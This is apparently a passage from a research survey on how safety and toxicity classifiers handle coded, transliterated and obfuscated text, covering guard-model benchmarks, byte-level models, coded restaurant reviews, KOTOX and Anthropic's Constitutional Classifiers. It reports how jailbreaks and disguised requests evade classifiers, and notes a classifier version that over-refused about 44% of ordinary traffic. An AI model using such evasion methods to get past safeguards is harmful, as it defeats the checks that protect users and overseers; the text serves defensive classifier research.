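| Llama Guard 3 | 82 | 76 | 25 |
| WildGuard | 81 | 44 | 17 |

The cipher column is easy to misread because its scores are averages over seven test sets, five of which seem to contain only harmful prompts. About half the prompts in the other two are harmless, so a classifier that flagged nothing would score about 14%, and one that flagged everything would score about 86%. WildGuard and PolyGuard score close to 14%, while AegisGuard scores close to 86%, which suggests that it flags almost any text it can't decode.

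OmniGuard's 73% could come from recognizing harmful content in some enciphered prompts, from flagging enciphered text indiscriminately, or both. Its training data included harmless enciphered prompts, which should have discouraged indiscriminate flagging. But its accuracy could still be fairly high even where the underlying model was close to guessing whether a sentence was positive or negative. The paper doesn't report the share of harmless enciphered prompts that OmniGuard flags, which would settle this.

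Some of OmniGuard's lead also came from having ciphers in its training data. When Verma and colleagues retrained PolyGuard on the same languages and ciphers, it averaged 75% on held-out languages and ciphers, compared with 82% for OmniGuard. A version of OmniGuard for images detected only 0.4% of harmful prompts shown as pictures of Base64 text, though it detected at least 98.8% of those that were rotated, mirrored or disguised by replacing words. The researchers acknowledge that OmniGuard may miss harmful content that the underlying model fails to interpret.

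### Training on more languages

Most multilingual classifiers are language models that developers have trained further on labelled examples in many languages. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) used 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. About 1.47 million were machine translations, and the rest came from real conversations with chatbots. On the paper's own test of 29,000 examples, its 7-billion-parameter classifier had an F1 score of 87 for detecting harmful requests, compared with 68 for Llama Guard 3.

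Alibaba's Qwen team claims in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) that its safety classifiers cover 119 languages and dialects. However, nearly half of the 1.19 million training examples are in Chinese or English, and the widest test covers about 40 languages. On that test, the largest version averaged an F1 of 85, compared with 47 for Llama Guard 3.

Qwen3Guard can also label a text "controversial", and its results depend heavily on whether the operator counts those texts as safe or unsafe. In 30 of the less widely tested languages, its F1 was 84 when they counted as unsafe and 44 when they counted as safe. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports a different multilingual comparison in which counting them as safe worked better, with an average of 87 against 79. The small version of the paper's own classifier averaged 84 in the same comparison.

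These scores are all for real languages. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* provides a rare comparison of several multilingual classifiers on plain and altered versions of the same harmful Russian requests. The eight alterations include writing Russian in Latin letters, inserting symbols, typing on the wrong keyboard layout, and mild changes such as putting everything in capitals.

| Classifier | Parameters | Harmful missed, plain | Harmful missed, altered | Harmless flagged, altered | Median time |
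|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 8% | 15% | 5% | 153 ms |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | 14% | 21% | 12% | 37 ms |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 8 billion | 10% | 21% | 3% | 72 ms |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6 billion | 12% | 31% | 5% | 17 ms |
| PolyGuard Smol | 0.5 billion | 22% | 41% | 8% | 77 ms |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 0.6 billion | 5% | 13% | 13% | 14 ms |

HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed the fewest altered requests, but its developers wrote the test and trained the model on five of the eight alterations, so the other results are more informative. PolyGuard's smallest version missed nearly twice as many requests once they were altered, even though Russian is one of PolyGuard's 17 languages. Larger versions of Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard missed fewer requests than smaller ones, so a model's size seems to matter as well as the languages it covers.

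### Reading bytes instead of word pieces

Computers store text as bytes, and an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte. The spellings "protest" and "pr0t3st" share five of their seven bytes, so a classifier that reads bytes can still use most of the word, even though a tokenizer may give the two spellings no tokens in common. Other kinds of coding preserve less of the word. A Cyrillic look-alike takes two bytes, both different from the Latin letter's, and "cebgrfg", which is "protest" in ROT13, matches the original in none of its seven positions.

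The best-known classifier of this kind is part of Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores comments for toxicity. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. At each position, the model scores blocks of one to four bytes and blends them according to their scores, then halves the length of the sequence to save computation. It learns how to score the blocks from data instead of using a fixed vocabulary.

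The researchers measured AUC, the probability that a toxic comment gets a higher score than a harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Across 11 languages, plus Hindi in Latin letters, the larger version averaged 0.919 and mT5, a word-piece model of similar size, averaged 0.906, so reading bytes helped only a little with ordinary text.

Researchers tested coded text by replacing between 10% and 50% of the letters in English comments with look-alike characters or strings, and sometimes deleting vowels. A smaller byte-level model beat the three others tested at every replacement rate, though all of them got worse as more letters changed. Further training on comments with 30% of the letters altered brought its AUC back to 0.860, the same as its score on plain text. The small version of mT5 recovered to 0.845, about 0.02 below its plain-text score.

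The advantage disappears on a test of subtle insults in ordinary words, where the larger byte-level model and mT5 both scored 0.607, even after training on similar examples. But after training on hateful uses of emoji, the larger byte-level model classified 90.8% of test sentences correctly, compared with 86.8% for mT5. Lees and colleagues suggest that the byte-level model can learn new symbols more easily because it has no fixed vocabulary.

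Perspective API will run until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw won't help users move to a replacement, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) treat the closure as a loss of research infrastructure, since many studies used the API's scores to measure toxicity. PolyGuard, Qwen3Guard and HiveTraceGuard-Pro all use models that read tokens, so they lack the byte-level model's advantage with altered spellings.

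### Where a language ends and a code begins

Many people write in ways that software can mistake for coded text, even though they aren't trying to hide anything. A Hindi speaker might text a friend "Kal bread banate hain, dough ready hai", which means "Let's make bread tomorrow, the dough is ready". The Hindi is written in Latin letters (transliteration), and the sentence mixes Hindi and English (code-switching).

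Russian typed on an English keyboard layout is even harder to classify. The word for "hi" is "привет", usually transliterated as "privet". Someone who forgets to switch layouts types "ghbdtn" instead, accidentally producing a letter-substitution cipher.

Multilingual classifiers handle mixed-language text fairly well, because their wide coverage means each part of the text is in a language they were trained on. On prompts that combined several languages, the larger PolyGuard model's F1 fell from 94 to 89, while that of MD-Judge, which had less multilingual training, fell from 91 to 50. The byte-level model in Perspective API had an AUC of 0.902 on comments that contained substantial amounts of two or more languages, compared with 0.873 for mT5.

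Text that mixes scripts within a word is harder for models to classify. Wang and colleagues found that people usually preferred Chinese characters disguised with look-alikes from other scripts to characters split into their Chinese parts. On a balanced subset of posts, models kept 76% of their correct verdicts with the look-alikes, compared with 84% with the split characters. Warning the models that the text might be disguised raised both figures by only about one percentage point.

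Such writing is often innocent, so treating it as suspicious risks flagging harmless requests. The taxonomy in *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) lists pinyin as a way to disguise a harmful request, but pairs it with a harmless request for help practising how to pronounce "ni hao ma" ("how are you?"). HiveTraceGuard-Pro flagged 26% of harmless Russian requests typed on the wrong keyboard layout, compared with about 5% of the same requests in plain Russian. Wang and colleagues advise against using visual irregularity as a sign of harm, since dialects, mixed scripts and creative typography aren't harmful in themselves.

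### Coded restaurant reviews

Some Chinese-speaking customers write negative reviews that they don't want the restaurant to understand, such as "Newspaper eat". The Chinese for "not tasty" is *bù hǎo chī*, which said quickly sounds like *bào chī*, literally "newspaper eat". Someone who knows both Chinese and English could easily miss the meaning, and translating the review into English before filtering wouldn't help because it is already in English.

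Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, collected 7,744 Chinese reviews of American businesses on Google Maps and found coded language in 900 of them. They sorted the coded expressions into seven classes. The last column shows how well DeepSeek-V3.2 identified each class, as an F1 score:

| Class | Example | Meaning | Reviews | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soundalike that is a real phrase | 炒鸡 ("fried chicken") | super | 333 | 0.47 |
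| Soundalike that isn't a real phrase | 灰常 ("grey often") | very | 292 | 0.59 |
| Letters standing for sounds | rmb | renminbi (Chinese currency) | 200 | 0.51 |
| Emoji | An elephant (*xiàng*) | like (*xiàng*) | 48 | 0.42 |
| Cipher | A nonsensical string | Not decoded | 47 | 0.74 |
| Look-alike characters | 口乞 ("mouth beg") | 吃 (eat) | 34 | 0.48 |
| Sound borrowed from another language | 古德 (*gǔ dé*, "old virtue") | good | 7 | 0.40 |

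Ciphers were the easiest class to identify, but only because nonsensical sentences stand out. The annotators couldn't decode them either. Converting the text to pinyin, as described earlier, could help with soundalikes but not with most other classes.

The researchers also asked five models simply whether each review contained coded language:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
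| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.46 |

Gemini caught the most coded reviews but wrongly flagged many ordinary ones. Qwen was right more often when it flagged a review, but it missed more than half of the coded ones. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

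Precision would be far lower in practice, because the researchers searched for coded reviews to build the dataset. In an unselected set of 5,391 restaurant reviews, only 19 (0.35%) were coded. If each model's error rates stayed the same at that frequency, about 5% of the reviews Gemini flagged and about 10% of those Qwen flagged would be coded. A developer who used such a model to find coded pages in a web corpus would mostly flag ordinary ones.

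Another test separated knowledge of Chinese from knowledge of the codes. The models guessed each review's star rating, and the researchers measured the average squared error. Qwen's error was 0.90 on ordinary reviews and 1.90 on coded ones, but it fell to 1.27 when the researchers replaced the coded expressions with their meanings. The same change reduced GPT-5 mini's error from 0.68 to 0.55, almost its level on ordinary reviews. Both models could evidently read the rest of the Chinese well enough, and much of their difficulty came from not knowing particular expressions. DeepSeek's error didn't fall, so missing vocabulary doesn't explain every mistake.

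Adding more Chinese training data may not fill the gap, because many of these codes are rare. Of the 184 distinct coded expressions in the dataset, 111 appear only once. Its reviews also end in 2022, so it doesn't cover codes invented since then. The annotators sometimes disagreed about what was coded. One expression looked like a coded soundalike but turned out to be Beijing dialect for "pull strings". Wan and colleagues count an expression as coded only if the writer meant to disguise it, and a classifier can't observe that intent directly.

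### How far language coverage helps, and what it costs

Wide language coverage helps most with transliteration, code-switching and words swapped for foreign equivalents, because the text is still in real languages. For misspellings and leetspeak, it helps less than reading bytes or using a larger model. It helps little with homoglyphs, which a table of look-alike characters can handle with fewer resources. The results for PolyGuard suggest that it does almost nothing for ciphers unless the training data includes them. With code words, it helps a classifier recognize the ordinary meaning but often not the coded one.

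The cost of scoring a whole corpus depends mainly on the classifier's size. A model needs about two operations per parameter to read a token and about six to train on it. If the developer classifies each token once and trains on it once, then

classification cost ÷ training cost ≈ classifier's parameters ÷ (3 × parameters the trained model uses per token)

For a model like Beam, which uses 23.4 billion parameters per token, this gives:

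| Classifier | Parameters used | Share of training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, smallest | 0.6 billion | 0.9% |
| Qwen3Guard, largest | 8 billion | 11% |
| OmniGuard | About 50 billion | 71% |

The figure for OmniGuard assumes that the developer runs Llama 3.3 70B only as far as layer 57. In a chatbot, OmniGuard adds almost no computation because the model is already processing the prompt. Verma and colleagues found that it classified a set of prompts in 0.04 seconds, while the next fastest classifier took 4.85 seconds. During pretraining, no such model is already running, so OmniGuard requires the most computation of the three.

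The byte-level model takes much less compute. Lees and colleagues' smaller version has 102 million parameters and handled 1,000 comments a second on one of Google's TPUv2 chips. At four bytes per token, a corpus of 550 billion tokens, the size used in *Deep Ignorance*, would make about 4.3 billion pieces of 512 bytes. Scoring them at that speed would take roughly 1,200 chip-hours, or less than a day on 64 chips.

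## Training classifiers on artificially coded examples

A developer can also train a classifier on examples of coded text. A program makes these by encoding text that people have already labelled, and the coded copies keep the original labels. This method, called augmentation, requires extra computation before and during training, but none when the classifier is in use.

### Making the training set

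Suppose again that bread is the unwanted subject. The developer would:

1. Divide the labelled sentences into a training set and a test set before coding anything, so that no test sentence is a copy of a training sentence.
2. Choose several kinds of coding and reserve some of them for testing.
3. Code copies of the training sentences with the other kinds, giving each copy the label of its original.
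4. Train the classifier on the plain and coded sentences together.
5. Measure recall and wrongful flags separately for plain text, for familiar codes and for the reserved ones.

| Text | Label | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Fold the dough four times | Bread | Training |
| F0ld th3 d0ugh f0ur t1m3s | Bread | Training |
| The museum closes at five | Other | Training |
| Th3 mus3um cl0s3s at f1v3 | Other | Training |
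| Onxr gur ybns hagvy qnex | Bread | Test only |
| Gur genva yrnirf ng fvk | Other | Test only |

The coded sentence about the museum is as important as the one about dough. Without it, every training sentence with digits inside its words would be about bread, and the classifier could label them all correctly by detecting digits alone. Once deployed, it would flag any leetspeak. On a platform where 900 of 1,000 coded posts are lawful, flagging them all gives a precision of 10%. A test set with only harmful coded posts would hide the problem, because recall would be 100%.

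Coding a few harmless examples isn't enough either. If 40% of the plain examples are harmful but 60% of the coded ones are, odd spelling is still evidence of harm. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports a version of this problem. The training data included 38,729 coded examples, about 8% of the total, made from both harmful and harmless text. Late in development, the developers adjusted how often they sampled each kind of coding, so that the share of harmful examples in each was closer to the share in the whole dataset.

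Their classifier still wrongly flags harmless requests more often when they are altered. Over seven rounds of adjustments to the data or the training method, changes that improved recall on altered harmful requests tended to increase false positives on altered harmless ones, and changes that reduced those false positives tended to lower recall. All these models had 0.6 billion parameters, so a larger one might do better on both.

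### KOTOX

*Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* describes KOTOX, a dataset whose design prevents the coding from giving away the label. Experts in Korean linguistics studied disguised text from sites such as Agoda, Google Maps and Booking.com and wrote 12 rules for reproducing it. Korean offers many ways to disguise a word, because each written syllable is a block of letters, and a reader can often recognize the block after one letter changes. The rules fall into five classes, shown here with rough English equivalents:

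| Class | What changes | English equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Phonological | Spelling, but not much of the sound | The proatest startz at nune |
| Iconological | Letters, for others that look similar | Th3 pr0t3st st4rts 4t n00n |
| Transliteration | The script or language of some words | The protest starts at mediodía |
| Syntactic | Spacing and the order of syllables | The portest sta rts at noon |
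| Pragmatic | Added symbols and emoji | The ♡ protest ♡ starts 《at》 noon |

The researchers started with 7,555 pairs of Korean sentences, each with a toxic sentence and a neutral counterpart, and kept the best 2,294. A program then made three coded versions of each pair, using rules from two, three and four classes respectively. It applied the same rules to both sentences, so a classifier can't use the kind of coding to tell which one is toxic.

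Each set in the dataset contains a neutral sentence, a matching toxic sentence and a coded version of each. The dataset can therefore be used for three tasks: classifying a coded sentence as toxic or neutral, restoring a coded neutral sentence to normal spelling, and rewriting a coded toxic sentence as a plain, neutral one.

For the first task, the researchers took three existing toxicity classifiers and trained each further on plain sentences, coded sentences or both. These are the F1 scores:

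| Further training | HateBERT, plain / coded | RoBERTa, plain / coded | XLM-R, plain / coded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 / 36 | 33 / 34 | 79 / 57 |
| Plain sentences | 77 / 66 | 92 / 70 | 95 / 54 |
| Coded sentences | 77 / 72 | 92 / 85 | 96 / 90 |
| Both | 78 / 71 | 93 / 87 | 96 / 88 |

The first two classifiers had learned mainly from English, so they had to learn Korean toxicity as well as the codes. XLM-R is multilingual, so it gives a cleaner comparison. Training it on plain Korean raised its score on plain sentences by 16 points but slightly lowered its score on coded ones. Training it on coded sentences instead raised both scores, so in this test augmentation did not reduce accuracy on ordinary text.

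Restoring the original text proved much harder than classifying the coded version, since a model can recognize an insult without recovering the whole sentence. On chrF, which scores the overlap in short character sequences between two texts from 0 to 100, further training raised the open-weight model Qwen2.5 from 15 to 36. GPT-4.1 reached 53 with five examples in its prompt, while three native speakers averaged 82.

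In the rewriting task, giving models five examples made their output more toxic, apparently because they decoded the insults but left them in. Further training reduced toxicity for all three open-weight models that received it.

The classification test used the same 12 rules as the training data, so it doesn't show how the classifiers would handle a new code. The closest test used 144 disguised reviews written by people, but it measured only restoration. Training on KOTOX raised Qwen2.5's restoration score on these reviews from 11 to 22, about half the gain it made on the artificial examples. The reviews came from some of the same sites that inspired the rules, so text from elsewhere might be harder.

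### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic used augmentation on a larger scale. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to keep chatbots from helping people make chemical and other weapons. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model without safety training write requests and answers for each item. They then made altered copies by translating, paraphrasing and disguising the text, sometimes in several ways at once. One classifier checks the user's prompt, and another scores the chatbot's answer as it appears and can stop it partway through.

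Outside testers spent an estimated 3,000-plus hours attacking an early version without finding a method that worked on all ten forbidden questions. But that version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable. For the next version, the researchers expanded the list of harmless content, used more kinds of alteration and switched to a smaller model. In an automated test on chemical weapons, Claude blocked 14% of attacks without these classifiers and 95% with them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot.

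Removing the synthetic harmless text from the training data, while keeping a general pool of ordinary conversations, greatly reduced the share of attacks the classifiers caught. The researchers set the classifiers' thresholds to keep wrongful refusals below a limit, so a classifier that separates harmless chemistry from dangerous chemistry more cleanly can use a stricter threshold. The improved classifiers still wrongly flagged 26% of a set of very difficult chemistry questions.

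Anthropic instructed its prompt classifier to flag any attempt to teach the chatbot a cipher, regardless of the message's content. This is reasonable for a chatbot whose users rarely need private ciphers, though it will annoy people who enjoy puzzles. On a social media platform, the same policy would penalize everyone who writes in algospeak.

The 2026 system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses the same kind of synthetic training data but judges each answer together with its prompt. In the final version, a very cheap probe reads the chatbot's internal activity and sends about 5.5% of conversations to a larger classifier. The researchers compared four designs:

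| Design | Added computation (2025 design = 100) | Serious failures per million attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Prompt and answer judged together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The fall in computation is large and clear, but the failure rates are less certain because testers found so few failures. They found one in about 198,000 attempts on the final design. At the 2025 design's failure rate, they would have expected 3.7 failures in that many attempts, and would have found one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The attacks that got past the earlier design generally spread a request across the exchange or disguised it, so that no part looked harmful by itself, and they often made the chatbot's answers less accurate.

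### Codes that were not in the training data

A classifier trained on ten codes might learn to read disguised text in general, or it might learn only those ten. An experimenter can tell by leaving one code out of training and comparing three miss rates on that code:

transfer = (A − H) ÷ (A − T)

A is the miss rate after training on plain text alone, H after training on the other codes, and T after training on all of them. If the rates were 70%, 60% and 30%, transfer would be (70 − 60) ÷ (70 − 30), or 25%. A score of 0% means the other codes didn't help, and 100% means they helped as much as training on the missing code.

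No published study appears to report all three rates for the same classifier and code. KOTOX reports the equivalents of A and T. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports H and T for Russian typed on the wrong keyboard layout. An earlier version of that classifier missed 35.7% of harmful requests in this form (T), and 62.6% when its developers removed the form from its training data (H). Transfer would be at most 58%, even if a classifier trained only on plain text missed every such request (A = 100%). If A were a more plausible 70%, transfer would be about 22%.

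The released classifier's results also suggest that it matters how closely a new alteration resembles familiar ones:

| Alteration | In training | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 4% | 5% |
| All lower case | No | 5% | 3% |
| All capitals | No | 7% | 17% |
| Informal rewriting | No | 31% | 11% |
| Latin letters | Yes | 8% | 13% |
| Inserted symbols | Yes | 10% | 8% |
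| Replaced symbols | Yes | 12% | 13% |
| Wrong keyboard layout | Yes | 13% | 26% |
| Random capitals | Yes | 14% | 19% |

The classifier caught most of the harmful requests written entirely in capitals, even though its training data included only random capitals. Informal rewriting caused by far the most misses. It changes the wording rather than the letters, and none of the training alterations resembled it. This suggests that the classifier may also miss harmful requests written in slang.

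Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *ContiGuard*. They altered English comments in nine ways, including repeated letters, swapped letters, asterisks and abbreviations, and trained a separate copy of a small classifier on each. Each copy did well on its own alteration and worse on nearly all the others, in many cases no better than guessing. Training on a single alteration is the least favourable case, because nothing in the training pushes the classifier to learn what different alterations have in common. When Górski and colleagues tested Baszta without normalization, the three alterations from its training data lowered its score much less on average than the other three. That comparison is only suggestive, because the alterations differ in difficulty.

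Anthropic's results are more encouraging. Sharma and colleagues built a set of 5,681 attacks from methods and alterations absent from the training data, and their classifiers blocked about 95% of them. Classifiers tended to catch more attacks when they were larger and when they were trained on more kinds of alteration. Larger prompt classifiers also had a smaller gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar attacks.

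However, the set mixed ciphers with translations, rewording and other tricks, so the overall figure may hide a weakness against particular codes. The system could also catch an attack by checking the chatbot's answer, which may be in ordinary English even when the prompt is in an unfamiliar code. The answer classifier did better on the unfamiliar attacks than on the familiar ones. A pretraining filter can check only the coded document.

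Training on artificially coded examples mainly protects small classifiers against the codes used in those examples and close variants of them. A large language model that can already decode many forms of text probably gains more general protection, but not against ciphers it can't decode.

All these tests also use alterations that the experimenters fixed in advance. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (Furniturewala and Zubiaga, 2025) instead used a program with full access to a classifier's internals to search for word substitutions that would fool it. The program succeeded on 33% to 69% of texts, depending on the classifier and dataset. Few writers of algospeak have that kind of access, but they can do a slower version of the same search by rewording a post until it stays up. The theoretical limits on filtering also rule out a training set that covers every possible code.

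### Keeping up with new slang

Code words are harder to augment because no spelling rule turns "protest" into "music festival". Somebody has to find the term first. Even then, simple substitution can produce misleading examples. If "The protest starts at noon" becomes "The music festival starts at noon", it keeps its original label, although the new sentence could also describe a concert. If only one in 50 posts with the phrase is about a protest, a classifier with no other information should give that meaning a 2% chance. The training examples therefore need context, such as placards in one post and a list of bands in another, and they need to include plenty of real music festivals.

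A platform could keep its examples up to date with a monthly routine:

1. Search recent posts for candidate terms. Useful places to look are posts that users reported but the classifier passed, and words that suddenly appear in new company. The rule that Guragain and colleagues used to pick out telltale words in game chat could produce a first list.
2. Ask people who know the community what each term means, who uses it and what innocent uses it has.
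3. Collect or write examples of both the coded and ordinary meanings, and have people check the labels.
4. Retrain the classifier on the new examples together with a sample of the old ones.
5. Test it on posts from after the training period, including lawful ones, and also on older codes.

The second step is the hardest to automate, because a language model may not have been trained on recent terms. Many terms also won't be worth the effort, since they may be as rare as most of the codes in the Chinese reviews that Wan and colleagues studied.

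The fourth step needs old examples because a classifier can lose earlier skills as it learns new ones. Kang and colleagues introduced their nine alterations one at a time, in four different orders, and updated a classifier after each one. After all nine, a classifier trained only on each new batch averaged 78% accuracy, compared with 86% for one trained on everything together. Eight existing methods for limiting this forgetting averaged between 63% and 81%.

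The paper's own method, ContiGuard, also reached 86%. It keeps a few old examples, tries to preserve how the classifier represents them, and gives the classifier a language model's notes on what each comment might mean. The notes helped most; without them, accuracy fell to 82%. ContiGuard did worst on abbreviations, at 81%. Of the nine alterations, abbreviations are the most like slang, because a reader has to know what the letters stand for.

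Retraining can be quick, taking about nine minutes per alteration with a fifth of the data. ContiGuard also did better on disguised comments written by real people when it trained on 20–60% of the artificial data than when it used all of it. Kang and colleagues think this is because their artificial alterations are more extreme than real ones. Adding more artificial examples can therefore improve a classifier's results on generated text while making it less accurate on text people write.

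A fixed test set loses value as people stop using the terms in it. Suppose that half the code words in use change every six months, and that a classifier catches 90% of posts with old terms and 30% of those with new ones. After a year, only a quarter of the terms in use are old, so its real recall is 45%:

0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.45

The classifier would still score 90% on the original test set. These numbers are invented, and no published study appears to have measured how quickly new code words replace old ones. A platform could find out by running an unchanged classifier on a newly labelled sample of posts each month.

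Test sets also become less reliable when developers use them repeatedly or when their contents get into training data. The classifier HiveTraceGuard-Pro caught 99.9% of one set of Russian attacks, but at least 27.1% of that set overlapped with its training data. The overlap check compared sequences of words, so it would have missed test items that appeared in the training data in coded form. The developers also reserved a small set that they used only once, after finishing the model. On that set, the classifier wrongly flagged 40 of 71 harmless chatbot replies (56%), compared with 4% on a set they had consulted during development. The reserved replies were mostly role-play, so the kind of text may explain much of the difference.

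### Coded documents for a pretraining filter

A developer can use the same method on a pretraining filter. For example, a program could code copies of the labelled documents that O'Brien and colleagues used to train their *Deep Ignorance* classifier. It should code some copies throughout and others in only one passage. The harmless copies should include biology papers and everyday forum threads. The developer should also add real pages by people who spell unusually for other reasons, such as dialect writers and language learners.

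Training on coded examples would do little good if a plain-text blocklist selects which documents the classifier sees, because most coded documents would still never reach it. To benefit, the developer would have to run the classifier on every document or, if that takes too much compute, on documents with unusually few characters per token as well as those the blocklist flags. The second option would still miss code words.

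An experiment to measure the gain could compare four filters:

| | Original classifier | Classifier trained with coded examples |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist first | Current design | Gain from augmentation alone |
| Every document scored | Gain from removing the blocklist | Gain from both |

The experimenters would choose, say, eight kinds of coding, train on six and test on all eight, then repeat with different pairs left out. They would set the thresholds so that all four filters removed the same share of harmless text. Otherwise, a filter could seem better just because it removed more text overall. About 350 harmful documents for each kind of coding would usually be enough to tell a recall of 60% from one of 70%. The test should also include coded pages that real people wrote, with labels from readers who understand them.

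Higher recall matters only if the missed documents would have taught the model something. The experimenters could test this by planting invented facts in coded documents, much as Gaber and colleagues did with cloned languages. They would then compare small models trained on each filtered corpus with one trained on the unfiltered corpus. If even the model trained on unfiltered text couldn't answer questions about the ROT13 documents, catching more of them would have no measurable benefit at that scale, and the developer could concentrate on misspellings and leetspeak.
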